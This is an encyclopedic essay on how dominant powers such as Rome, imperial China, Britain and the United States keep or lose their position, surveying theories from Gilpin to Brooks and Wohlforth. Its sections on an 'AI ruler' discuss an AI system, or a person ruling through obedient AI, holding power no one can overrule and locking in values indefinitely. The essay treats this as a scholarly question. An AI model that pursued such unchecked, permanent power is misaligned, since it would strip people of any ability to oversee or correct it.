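# Why dominant powers last or fall, and whether an AI ruler would share their weaknesses

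## Dominant powers and the ways they lose their position

A dominant power is a state or ruler with far more power than anyone within reach who might resist. Rome held that position around the Mediterranean for centuries. In 1925 the British Empire covered about 35 million square kilometres, a quarter of the world's land outside Antarctica, according to *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. Nearly all such powers have lost their position, some within a lifetime and a few only after a thousand years or more.

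Historians and scholars of international relations disagree about why dominant powers last or fall. One school holds that dominance undermines itself, because rivals become alarmed and learn the leader's techniques, and because dominance becomes more expensive to maintain as it grows. Another holds that dominance tends to entrench itself, because a leader can buy allies, deter challengers and write rules that suit it. Some writers on artificial intelligence have recently asked whether a ruler with no natural lifespan, or one whose machines always obey, could keep power indefinitely.

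### Empire, hegemon and unipolarity

An empire is a state that controls the politics of other, formerly separate societies, directly or through local rulers. Rome is the standard example. Michael Doyle's *Empires* (1986) similarly defines empire as a relationship in which one state controls "the effective political sovereignty of another political society", as quoted on Wikisum, a set of summaries by graduate students. Doyle also required that control last ten or twenty years, which rules out raids and brief occupations. In *The Persistence of Empires*, the historians Burbank and Cooper (2011) add that an empire keeps its peoples distinct and ranks them as it absorbs them. The French Republic of the mid-twentieth century, for example, had citizens in Guadeloupe, subjects in much of Africa, and protectorates where a king or sultan stayed formally sovereign under French administrators.

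A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main rules between states without governing the others. Political economists began using the term widely in the 1970s, according to the encyclopedia article *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, and they had the United States in mind. After 1945, the United States led the design of the trade and currency rules under which Western Europe and Japan recovered, but those countries still chose their own governments.

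The line between hegemony and empire is blurred. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth define hegemony more strictly, as effective control over another state's foreign policy. They place it on a scale from anarchy, where no state stands above the rest, to a single empire. Even Rome had neighbours it could not command, among them the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes.

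Still, the distinction is useful here, because a hegemon has to watch other governments, while an emperor also has to watch his own governors. Nexon and Wright argue in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* (2007) that once relations become imperial, the most important politics is between the imperial centre, its local intermediaries and other groups in the provinces, and divide-and-rule replaces the balance of power between states.

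Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger overall than any other. The term describes the state's resources, not what it achieves with them. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, also require that state to lead in every relevant category, from population and territory to wealth, arms and competent institutions. Their example is the United States after the Soviet collapse. In 2006 it had 27.5 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and 46 per cent of world military spending, yet it spent only about 4 per cent of its national income on its military. A state can be a hegemon without the system being unipolar, as the United States was among its allies during the Cold War, when the world had two poles.

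### Relative and absolute decline

A state can lose dominance without becoming poorer if others grow faster. This is called relative decline, while absolute decline means that the state's own wealth or strength shrinks. The political scientist Robert Ralston, writing in 2023 for the research network Security in Context, points out that the two can occur together or separately. For example, a country in recession is still rising relative to rivals whose recessions are worse.

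Whether a power has declined depends partly on what it is compared with. Ralston quotes the international-relations scholar Matthew Kroenig, who observed that the United States produced 25 per cent of world output in 1980, in 1995 and again in 2023. Its share of the world economy had not fallen, but it had declined sharply relative to China, whose share was 5.5 per cent in the 2006 figures that Ikenberry and colleagues give and roughly three times that by 2023. In a study that Harvard's Belfer Center summarises, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent use the term "acute relative decline" for cases in which a great power drops a place in the ranking by share of world production. They find eighteen since 1870. Contemporaries can also misjudge whether a power is declining. The American scholars who debated in the 1970s what would follow American hegemony all believed it was already fading, but according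 to *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity* they were mistaken.

### Seven ways to lose dominance

Economic overtaking is only one route down. The historical cases suggest at least seven:

- A rival outgrows the leader. Britain's economy kept expanding in the late nineteenth century, but those of the United States and Germany expanded faster.
- A coalition defeats it. Britain, Russia and their allies did this to Napoleon's France.
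- It runs out of means. Philip II of Spain suspended payments to his creditors four times between 1557 and 1596, while his armies fought on several fronts.
- Insiders seize it. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers of the sultans of Egypt, killed their sultan and took power. By Taagepera's figures the state was slightly larger two years later than it had been before.
- It breaks up when a ruler dies. Harsha, who built a kingdom of about a million square kilometres in northern India, died in the 640s, and the kingdom fell apart soon after.
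- Its subjects stop obeying. Spain held 13.7 million square kilometres in 1810 and less than one million in 1830, after most of Latin America had won independence.
- A shock arrives from outside, such as a plague, a change of climate or an enemy nobody knew existed.

A dominant power can lose its position in several ways at once. The Inca empire covered about two million square kilometres in 1527 and was gone by 1535. Short accounts usually attribute its fall to Spanish conquest, but an epidemic, probably of smallpox that Europeans had carried to the Americas, seems to have killed the emperor some years before the Spaniards reached the Inca heartland. Two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne, and the Spaniards found willing allies among peoples the Incas had conquered. If the emperor had been immune to disease, there might have been no civil war, but the Spaniards would still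 have had steel, horses and resentful Inca subjects to recruit.

Scholars call a cause structural if it arises from a power's position or organisation and so recurs from case to case, and contingent if it could easily have happened differently, like the epidemic among the Inca. The Inca collapse had both kinds of cause, which is one reason the argument over decline has lasted so long.

### When does an empire end?

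Explaining why a power fell requires first deciding when it fell, which is hard. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor to reign in Italy, and many textbooks date the end of the Roman Empire to that year. But its eastern half continued from Constantinople, under emperors who called themselves Roman, until the Ottomans took the city in 1453. Historians settled on the name "Byzantine" for it only later. Counting from 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor, the empire lasted about 500 years if it ended in 476 and almost 1,500 if it ended in 1453.

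In China, dynasties fell, but the imperial system kept returning. Burbank and Cooper note that successive dynasties claimed one imperial tradition for more than two thousand years, and that officials chosen by merit and paid by the state served even dynasties founded by foreign conquerors, the Mongols and the Manchus. In 1644 the last Ming emperor to rule from Beijing hanged himself as rebels entered the city, and the Manchus took it within weeks. His dynasty ended, but the ministries kept working and candidates still sat the examinations.

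How long a power lasts depends on whether "power" means a ruler, a dynasty, a state or a set of values, because one can end while others continue. Egypt's ruling dynasty fell in 1250, but the state survived. The Roman state lasted through a change in its values, as the government persecuted Christians in 303 but made Christianity the official religion before the end of the century.

Quantitative studies need a rule for deciding when one state ends and another begins. Taagepera counts successive regimes on roughly the same territory as one continuous state if the gap between them is shorter than 30 per cent of the first one's duration. Under this rule, the Manchu empire and the People's Republic are a single state, although a revolution abolished the throne in between, while the Ming empire is separate from the Mongol one before it. A historian of the imperial institution would do nearly the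 opposite. Taagepera also measures duration as the time a state spends above half of its largest stable size. By this measure, the Ottoman Empire lasted 390 years from 1525, though its dynasty reigned for more than six hundred.

Land area is a rough proxy for power. Taagepera concedes that the weakening Ottomans lost rich and populous land in the Balkans but gained a similar area in the Sahara. Spain nearly doubled its territory between 1640 and 1780, while it ceased to be one of Europe's leading powers.

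### The recurring cases

Eight powers come up often in the debate. The dates below are conventional and approximate, and the last column gives common explanations, most of which are disputed by some historians.

| Power | Rough dates | Form of dominance | How it lost its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 27 BC–AD 476 (west), 1453 (east) | Empire | West: civil wars, shrinking revenue, invasion. East: lost provinces, then Ottoman conquest |
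| Imperial China | 221 BC–1912, with long breaks | Empire under many dynasties | Revolts and conquests ended dynasties; a revolution ended the throne |
| Mongols | 1206–1368 | Empire | Division among heirs, then revolt in China |
| Ottomans | c. 1300–1922 | Empire | Stronger European rivals, revolts in the provinces, defeat in the First World War |
| Habsburg Spain | 1516–1700 | Empire and leading power in Europe | War debts, revolts, hostile coalitions, a king without an heir |
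| Dutch Republic | c. 1600–1713 as a leading power; state ended 1795 | Leader in trade, shipping and finance | Larger rivals and the cost of fighting them |
| Britain | c. 1815–1945 | Overseas empire; hegemon at sea and in trade | Faster growth elsewhere, two world wars, colonial independence |
| United States | 1945 onwards | Hegemon; sole pole after 1991 | Still the strongest state; its lead is in dispute |

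The Dutch Republic fits least well, because hardly anyone would call it dominant in the sense that Rome was. It led the world in commerce, but it was small, and in 1672 a French army overran much of it in a few weeks.

Scholars disagree about whether the United States is still the world's only dominant power. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth maintain that it remains far enough ahead of all other countries, including China, for the world to count as unipolar. Joshua Shifrinson, in an article on the Cato Institute's website, accepts that it is still the most powerful country but draws the opposite conclusion from their own indicators, and calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". They disagree partly about how large a lead unipolarity requires. In 2009, Ikenberry and colleagues thought the American lead was beyond serious doubt, but they also expected unipolarity to give way eventually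 to another distribution of power.

### Ruling through other people

Several of the seven ways dominant powers lose their position stem from what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when they have their own aims and you cannot fully observe them. An emperor (the principal) cannot collect taxes or command armies two thousand kilometres away, so he sends a governor (the agent). The governor may keep part of the revenue and blame the harvest, which the emperor cannot easily check. A governor with too few troops will lose the province to invaders, but one with enough to defend it can also march on the capital. Burbank and Cooper call intermediaries "essential but dangerous" and describe three sources of them, each with its own drawback. Settlers and officials from the centre have useful skills but know little about the place, and they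 may build an independent society, as they did in British and Spanish America. Local elites cost little to employ and are well informed, but they have their own followings. The third source is people cut off from their communities, as the Mamluks of Egypt had been. The Ottomans, for example, took boys from Christian villages in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them in the palace, so that their only tie was to the sultan.

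### What an AI ruler would change

Some of these causes depend on the ruler and the ruler's servants being human, which an AI ruler might change. Emperors died, generals rebelled and governors sent false reports, whereas a neighbour could grow faster whoever ruled. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) draws on this difference. It assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argues that people could then build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. This would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to change. A set of values and an institution to enforce them would persist, even if every individual machine wore out and was replaced. The paper argues that this would be feasible, but mostly leaves aside how likely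 anyone is to do it.

"AI ruler" can mean an AI system that holds dominant power and that no person can overrule. It can also mean a person or small group that rules through obedient AI systems, which do the work of soldiers, police and officials. Neither exists today. How either might come to power is a separate question from whether it could stay there.

An emperor relies on governors who may pursue their own goals. A human who rules through AI avoids this problem if the systems really are obedient, but that person still ages, may quarrel with partners, and must leave power to somebody. An AI system that rules in its own right has no natural lifespan and can copy itself. The copies may be its main weakness, because it has to make sure that they, and the improved versions that replace them, keep pursuing the same goals. This is also a principal-agent problem, even though the agent may be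 almost identical to the principal.

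## The view that dominance undermines itself

Scholars who hold this view think even a well-governed dominant power tends to lose its lead. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, made the fullest case for it in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He borrowed his method from economics and treated states as if they weighed the costs of each policy against its benefits.

### Gilpin: costs that outrun income

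Gilpin begins with an international order in equilibrium, meaning that no powerful state expects to gain enough from changing it to justify the effort. Eventually one state grows faster than the others. It then expands through conquest, trade or political pressure until the effort of expanding further would equal the gain.

A state that stops there is still not safe. Suppose an empire can take four provinces that yield 10, 8, 6 and 4 units of revenue a year, and each needs a garrison that costs 4. It takes all four and has 12 units left after paying the soldiers. If its neighbours then acquire better weapons and each garrison has to grow to a cost of 6, the surplus falls to 4, even though the empire has lost no land or revenue.

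Gilpin argues that costs usually do rise in this way, and faster than income. He divides national income into protection, consumption and investment. The most effective weapons become more expensive over time, and rising rivals force the leader to buy more of them. Consumption grows too, as ordinary people come to expect comforts once limited to the rich, and governments find it hard to refuse them. That leaves less to invest, so the economy grows more slowly and the next generation faces a harder choice among the three. For example, in the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic taxed land to pay for its fleets and armies, which raised the price of food. Workers then demanded higher wages, Dutch goods became less competitive, and Britain pulled ahead, though the Dutch did not become poorer.

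The leader's knowledge spreads to other states, which is called diffusion. Germanic tribes learned Roman ways of fighting, and the Mongols acquired Chinese metalworking before they conquered China. Gilpin thinks a leader can delay diffusion but not stop it. He argues that states at the edge of the system often gain most, because they are close enough to learn from the leader but far enough away to stay out of the wars at the centre. This point comes partly from the historian Arnold Toynbee, who observed that Macedon and Rome overshadowed the Greek cities, and that Spain and France later did the same to the cities of Renaissance Italy.

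Eventually the leader can no longer afford to defend all the territory, prestige and rules that it won in the last settlement, and a challenger is strong enough to demand a larger share. Gilpin finds that war has been the main way of resolving this mismatch between power and position, though he accepts that states can adjust peacefully. He calls a war that decides which state will dominate a hegemonic war. The winner imposes a new settlement, and the process starts again.

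A leader that sees this coming has several options, and Gilpin finds a danger in each. It can raise taxes, but the French monarchy did this to keep up with Britain and helped bring on the revolution of 1789. It can attack the challenger early, as Sparta attacked Athens in 431 BC, but statesmen soon lose control of such wars. (Sparta won after 27 years, then lost its primacy to Thebes a generation later.) It can also retreat. In the example of the four provinces, giving up the poorest would raise the surplus from 4 to 6. But allies may take a retreat as a sign of weakness and look for a new protector. Britain handled its retreat fairly well in the decades before 1914, when it gave way to the United States in several disputes and won its friendship.

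Gilpin presents this as a plausible account of history that he has not tested, and by a "law" he means a tendency that other developments can offset. Imperial China offset it for centuries by improving its techniques and settling its southern frontier. Venice's rulers moved money between defence and investment as needed, and Byzantium survived partly by giving up western provinces it could not afford to hold. These exceptions make the argument hard to refute, because any power that lasts can be explained as having offset the tendency. The tendency also has no fixed timescale. By Gilpin's reckoning, the Byzantine and Chinese empires lasted a millennium and British hegemony about a century.

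Some of Gilpin's judgements have aged badly. In 1981 he described American dominance as under severe strain and suggested that the Soviet bloc had an advantage because it could hold down consumption to spend more on arms. Ten years later the Soviet Union had dissolved without a war between the two, and the United States was the only superpower. In *Of ghosts and other spectres*, Fortmann and Haglund (2014) take the way the Cold War ended as a reason to doubt that great-power war must keep recurring. A defender of Gilpin could answer that the Soviet Union was the one whose commitments exceeded its means. That is plausible, but it means that the costs of rivalry broke the challenger and left the leader stronger.

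### Who pays for open trade and security

Hegemonic stability theory applies similar reasoning to the services a leader provides to other states. Safe sea lanes, a stable currency and a market that stays open in a slump are close to what economists call public goods, because countries can benefit from them without paying. Each country would rather let another pay, so these services may not exist unless one country is large enough to gain even when it pays alone.

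The economic historian Charles Kindleberger used this idea in *The World in Depression* (1973) to explain why the slump of 1929–39 was so deep and long. Someone had to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending abroad and rescue failing banks. Before 1914 Britain had done much of this. In 1930 the United States raised its tariffs instead, and in 1931, when Austria's largest bank failed, no government lent enough to stop the panic from spreading to Germany and then to Britain. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein summarises the argument in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* by saying that Britain was unable to lead between the wars and the United States was unwilling.

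Stephen Krasner sharpened the theory in 1976. He argued that world trade is most open when one state is dominant and still rising, because a large, advanced economy gains most from open markets and can reward or punish smaller economies. He tested this against tariffs and trade since 1820 and found that it fitted only three of his six periods, doing badly for 1900–13, the years between the wars and the years after 1960. Krasner attributed the misses to delay. Britain kept to free trade after it had lost its lead, and the United States was slow to adopt a leader's policies after it had become the largest economy. Goldstein also reports that Timothy McKeown called the theory's predictive record poor and suggested that trade opens when the world is prosperous and closes when it is depressed, whoever leads.

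Gilpin argues that a dominant state will defend the existing order in its own interest, so smaller states have little reason to contribute and the dominant state ends up overpaying. Britain's attempt to make its American colonists pay more towards their own defence set off a revolution. Gilpin also quotes an estimate that American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s was fifty to a hundred times what Britain had spent in the 1860s, after adjusting for prices. However, part of that difference reflects the much larger American economy, and in 2006, when the United States was the only superpower, it still spent only a small share of its income on its military.

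Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepted that American power was declining but denied that cooperation had to decline with it. International institutions let governments see whether others are keeping their promises and spare them from bargaining afresh over each dispute. A hegemon may be needed to set them up, but once they exist, their members have reasons to keep them going. When the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, it ended the currency system it had designed, but the International Monetary Fund carried on. In 1979 the main trading countries agreed on another round of tariff cuts. Keohane's argument suggests that rules written by a leader can survive the loss of its lead in power.

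Duncan Snidal went further in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), arguing that a small group of states can supply the same goods. Suppose patrolling a sea route costs 10 a year and is worth 12 to the leader and 3 to the next-largest trading state. The leader pays, and the other rides free. If the leader declines until the patrols are worth 8 to it and 7 to the second state, neither will pay alone, but both gain if they split the bill. The leader's decline gives the second state a reason to contribute, because it can no longer count on anyone else to pay. Snidal also pointed out that a strong leader can compel others to pay, as Athens did when it collected tribute from its allies, though the allies revolted over it. Free-riding is therefore a weaker reason to expect decline than it seems, because the leader can share the cost or pass it on.

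### When a challenger draws level

Power transition theory also starts from uneven growth, but it is mainly about when that growth leads to war. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed it in the 1950s, pictured the world as a pyramid with the dominant state at the top and the other great powers just below. A challenger usually becomes strong after the leader and its friends have divided up the benefits of the existing order. It finds its share too small, expects to keep growing, and may fight for more. Organski thought a leader far ahead of everyone was fairly safe and that the danger came when a dissatisfied state drew level, whereas believers in the balance of power expect equal strength to keep the peace.

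*The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981) traces a country's power mainly to domestic sources: the size of its population, the productivity of its economy and its government's ability to raise money and organise people. If this is right, a dominant country can do little about its relative decline. It can break up a hostile alliance, but it cannot easily stop a populous country from industrialising.

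They tested the theory on pairs of leading states between 1860 and 1975, using national output as the measure of power and looking at spans of about twenty years. There were twenty observations:

| Relation between the two states | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly stronger | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

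All five wars came where one state was overtaking the other, which fits the theory well. If overtaking had nothing to do with war, the chance of this pattern would be only about one in sixty. But that calculation treats the five as separate events, and a single world war involves several pairs of states. If they amounted to only two independent wars, the chance would be about one in four. Half of the overtakings also passed without war, which Organski's theory explains by saying that those challengers were content with the existing order. The United States overtook Britain in this way, though even a peaceful overtaking ends the leader's primacy.

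Woosang Kim's *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992) extended the test back to 1648–1815, before industry could make one country suddenly outgrow another. He measured power by army size, population and naval strength, plus the strength of each side's likely allies. War again became more likely as the two sides approached equality. In his illustration, the estimated probability of war rises from 62 to 96 per cent as the weaker side goes from about a seventh of the stronger side's power to full equality. Both figures depend on where he fixes his other variables, so the direction matters more than the exact figures. Kim also counts pairs of states, which he concedes did not all act independently. His result changes the theory by allowing a challenger to reach parity by finding allies as well as by growing.

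Organski and Kugler also found that countries defeated in major wars suffered enormous losses, but in less than twenty years returned to where they would have been without the war. They called this the phoenix factor. If this holds generally, a dominant power that defeats its challenger sets it back by only a couple of decades.

There are two reasons not to take it quite so far. West Germany and Japan regained their economic strength after 1945, but as allies of the United States with American troops on their soil, so they did not become military challengers again. They were also able to recover only because the victors had left them in existence, whereas Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and so prevented its recovery.

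### Allison's cases and Modelski's cycles

Graham Allison of Harvard popularized the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The term refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who thought that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens had made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015) lists Allison's sixteen cases from the past five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war. The four exceptions are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the American rise past Britain, the Cold War, and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe. Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands by treaty because both crowns were short of money and the pope could threaten to excommunicate them.

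Twelve wars in sixteen cases are not a reliable basis for putting the chance of war between the United States and China at 75 per cent. Richard Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, objects that Allison's definitions are unclear, that he leaves out other causes of war, and that the way he chose his cases biases the result. Hanania says Allison himself acknowledges that the work might not withstand statistical scrutiny. The definitions do seem loose. The Belfer Center file lists France as the ruling power of western Europe in the early sixteenth century and the Habsburgs as the ruling power of central Europe at much the same time, and it treats more than 150 years of wars between the Habsburgs and the Ottomans as a single case. Graduate students and faculty at NYU who repeated the exercise found twenty-one cases, then set aside three that they considered quarrels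 over succession or religion with little bearing on China today.

A more important problem for the question of whether dominance lasts is that Allison counts wars, not falls from power. England fought the Dutch Republic repeatedly between 1652 and 1674, so the case is among the twelve that ended in war, but Dutch dominance held, according to the Belfer Center's own file. Portugal avoided war with Spain in 1494, so it is among the four that didn't, but the king of Spain took over Portugal in 1580.

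George Modelski claimed that dominance rises and falls in a regular cycle. In his theory of long cycles, a global war lasting about a generation produces one world leader, whose authority then declines over roughly a century until the next global war. He listed five such wars, beginning in 1494, 1579, 1688, 1792 and 1914, which produced as leaders Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain twice and the United States. The four intervals between these dates range from 85 to 122 years, and four are too few to tell a regular cycle from a coincidence. The list also depends on disputable choices. Modelski counts the two world wars as one, and other historians of the same cycles consider Spain, not Portugal, the leading power of the sixteenth century. Goldstein adds that Modelski never explained why the cycle should take a hundred years rather than fifty or a hundred and fifty.

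Layton Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, uses Modelski's theory to compare the United States today with Britain between 1885 and 1914, though he does not try to prove that the cycle predicts anything. He finds that the United States is declining on more measures of power than Britain was, but has a wider lead over its main rival, and that China is gaining on every measure faster than Germany did. His forecasts nevertheless cast doubt on whether China will come close to matching American power in the coming decades. On Organski's theory, China's failure to catch up would delay the most dangerous period, perhaps permanently. Mandle is less reassured, because governments act on their beliefs about a rival's power, and they may believe that China has caught up when it has not.

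## The view that dominance entrenches itself

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, most scholars of international relations expected American primacy to be brief. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it a "unipolar moment", and Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, thought other great powers would soon restore the balance. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, recalls that forecasters expected the challenger to be China, India, a recovered Russia or a united Europe. More than twenty years later, none of them had matched American power.

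### A lead too large to challenge

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American primacy would last because the lead was so large. Suppose the leader has 50 units of military strength and five other states have 8 each. Together the five have only 40, so none of them gains by starting a coalition. If the leader slips to 35, the five could outweigh it, but if one stayed out, the other four would have only 32. Each state therefore does better by staying on good terms with the leader, which scholars call bandwagoning, than by provoking it and hoping the others follow.

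Geography also helps the United States stay dominant, because it is an ocean away from the other large powers, which are close to one another. If China builds up its military, Japan and India have reason to worry before the United States does, and they may partly contain China themselves. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States would not stay involved abroad.

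This explains why weaker states might not challenge a leader, but not why they would stay weaker. Gilpin expected the leader's techniques to spread until rivals caught up. Brooks and Wohlforth answer in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth has become much harder to turn into military strength. Before 1914, Germany needed little more than a decade to build a fleet that matched Britain's technologically. Developing a nuclear submarine too quiet to track takes far longer, because it depends on skills that engineers accumulate over decades.

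In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) tried to measure the United States' remaining lead. They compared how much American and Chinese equipment there was of thirteen kinds that allow a country to control the open sea, the air and space, from satellites to heavy transport aircraft. China had less than a fifth as much as the United States in eight of them. They also reported that foreigners paid American owners $125 billion a year to use patents and other intellectual property, about ten times what they paid Chinese owners. But China's receipts had been below $1 billion in 2014, so it was catching up quickly on this measure. Brooks and Wohlforth accepted that the American lead had narrowed since the 1990s and called the result "partial unipolarity". In their earlier article, they had called the concept of unipolarity "totally inadequate" for tracking changes in the American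 position.

Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, objects to judging great powers by whether they match the leader. In his view, a great power has only ever had to influence what other leading states do in peacetime and fight respectably in war. Austria-Hungary counted as a great power in 1914 although its industry was backward, and the Soviet Union never equalled American technology. China therefore needs only good enough equipment, which it makes in large quantities. Shifrinson also notes that American policymakers, despite a defence budget approaching $1 trillion, say they cannot meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and are courting India and Japan for help against China.

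Brooks and Wohlforth replied that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would all pass Shifrinson's test. So would France, Britain and later Japan during the Cold War, which nearly everyone describes as a contest between two powers.

Much of this disagreement is about a word, since both sides accept that the United States faces tighter limits than it did in the 1990s. Those limits matter more than the word for whether its dominance will last, because Wohlforth originally argued that no one would risk America's concentrated hostility. Brooks and Wohlforth now agree that Russia and China are prepared to test it, though they think that neither rival's position would be transformed even if China took Taiwan and Russia took a fifth of Ukraine. If they are right, a dominant power's lead can stop deterring smaller challenges well before the lead disappears.

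### Rules and networks that are costly to leave

Keohane had argued that international institutions can outlive a leader's primacy, and G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that they can also prolong it. A state that has just won a great war is usually stronger than it will be later, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. If the victor accepts rules that limit its own freedom, weaker states have less reason to arm against it. After 1945 the United States gave its allies a voice in NATO, and they accepted American commanders and bases. More people and budgets come to depend on such an arrangement as it continues.

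A state powerful enough to be worth restraining is also powerful enough to break the rules. The British political economist Susan Strange thought the United States' ability to do so showed how much power it still had. In the 1980s, when many American scholars were writing about lost hegemony, she argued that they had overlooked structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which others have to choose. She saw four sources of it: security, production, finance and knowledge. After the United States ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, it was other governments that had to adjust, and they kept using dollars.

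Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how a state can use its authority over the hubs of international networks as a weapon. Banks send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium, and large dollar payments usually pass through banks under American jurisdiction. A government with authority over these hubs can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

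Drezner (2026) points out in *Network and Structural Power* that a government can cut one country off from a network and still threaten all the rest, whereas sending troops to one place leaves fewer for another. Networks also become more useful as more people join, so members lose more by leaving. Drezner finds that after two decades of growing financial coercion by Washington, the world's move away from the dollar remains marginal.

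But he does not think this power is secure. Before 2022, officials in Russia, Europe and the United States believed that gas pipelines gave Moscow a hold over Europe. When Russia invaded Ukraine, European countries found other suppliers faster than almost anyone had expected, and Russia had no pipelines to carry the same gas elsewhere. Drezner argues that countries join a network only if they expect its owner to coerce them rarely or never, and that the United States now pressures its allies as well as its enemies. The restraint that Ikenberry describes and the coercion that Farrell and Newman describe therefore work against each other, because every use of a chokepoint gives the other members a reason to build a way around it.

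### Nuclear weapons and the end of hegemonic war

In Gilpin's account, challengers have mainly replaced leading powers through war. Monteiro argues that nuclear weapons have made such wars so destructive that the United States could remain the strongest military power even if another country's economy became larger. A rising state usually arms because others might use force to stop its growth. Once its nuclear arsenal can deter any attacker, it has much less need for fleets and bases around the world.

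Monteiro says his argument holds only if the leader leaves rising states room to grow. If the leader tries to hold back their economies or extend its military control in their region, they have a reason to arm. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China, which is close to the policy he warned against.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, doubted that accommodation would be enough. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, a collection of reviews by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), he argued that if nuclear deterrence is so reliable, it makes smaller wars safer to fight, and that China wants things that growth alone will not bring, such as Taiwan. Monteiro had stressed that Chinese military spending stayed at about 2 per cent of national income. Beckley answered that the budget had still grown by 170 per cent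 in a decade because the economy had grown so fast, and that the United States had pushed the European powers out of the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century while spending only 1 per cent of its income on its military.

Nuclear weapons protect the challenger as well as the leader. If the United States tried to destroy China as Rome destroyed Carthage, it would risk its own cities, so it cannot use a preventive war to stop China from overtaking it. Nuclear weapons also do not hold a state together, since the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up.

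Dominance also doesn't keep a state out of war. By Monteiro's count in *Unrest Assured*, the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, always against states too weak to deter it.

### The American position in 2026

Wohlforth's warning about a leader that fails to stay involved has become central to the debate. Wertheim (2026) argues in *The End of Primacy Without Pain* that American aims abroad have grown more demanding while Americans want their government to concentrate on problems at home. Rose writes in *After Hegemony* that Washington has had enough of the burdens of leadership. Drezner cites international students as one advantage the country is giving away, noting that their enrolment at American universities fell by 17 per cent in the autumn of 2025 while European and East Asian universities gained foreign students.

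Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, worries more about a government that uses its position to extract concessions from friends and rivals alike than about withdrawal. He expects this to work for a while and then fail, because other states can reduce their dependence on the United States. He bases this partly on the claim that China is now an economic and military peer, but Brooks and Wohlforth's figures from three years earlier do not support that claim.

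The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* is harsher, noting that the United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025 and still failed to bring down the Iranian government, which then closed the Strait of Hormuz. This is good evidence that American influence has limits, but weaker evidence that American resources have shrunk, since the United States also failed in Vietnam, sixteen years before it became the only superpower.

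No other country has taken over the American role so far. China did not try to replace the United States in the Persian Gulf during the Iran war, and *Will China replace America on the world stage* (Hass, 2026) reports that Beijing saw no urgent need to. *American Power* (Wu, 2026) reports that Chinese strategists are again debating whether American hegemony is in irreversible decay. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) rejects the growing consensus that the American-led order is finished, and warns that believing it could help make it true.

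### How the longest-lived empires survived

American primacy since the Cold War has lasted about thirty-five years, which is too short a time to show that dominance entrenches itself. Some empires lasted many times longer, though most did so by changing a great deal.

The eastern Roman Empire came close to destruction in the seventh century. Persian armies overran Syria and Egypt, and the emperor Heraclius recovered them by 629. Within about fifteen years Arab armies had taken both provinces for good, and the empire lost most of its tax revenue as a result. The people of Constantinople had already lost their free bread in 618, because it depended on Egyptian grain.

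The government survived by finding a cheaper way to keep an army. It pulled its remaining field armies back into Anatolia and quartered each one in a district that supported it, mostly with food and equipment instead of coin. These districts grew into provinces called themes, whose generals eventually took charge of civil government too. Historians still dispute when soldiers began to receive land. Officials kept assessing and collecting a land tax, and in the tenth century emperors could pay for offensives that won back Crete and Antioch.

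The empire also survived because the walls of Constantinople held against two great sieges and Arab civil wars twice gave the emperors time to recover. The reorganisation made generals more dangerous to the emperor, and between 695 and 717 the throne changed hands seven times through force or the threat of it. The state outlasted the crisis, but the Arab caliphate was much stronger for the next two centuries.

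In China, a way of governing survived changes of dynasty. The Sui dynasty reunited the country in 589 after more than three centuries of almost unbroken division, and soon began choosing some officials by written examination. Under the Song dynasty, from the late tenth century, examinations became a main route to high office, and clerks recopied the papers so that examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting. Ambitious families across the country spent years teaching their sons the same books, hoping for a post that only an emperor could give. A conqueror therefore found thousands of educated men who wanted the court restored, and he could send them to govern provinces where they had no relatives. The Manchus, for example, held the highest examination within two years of taking Beijing.

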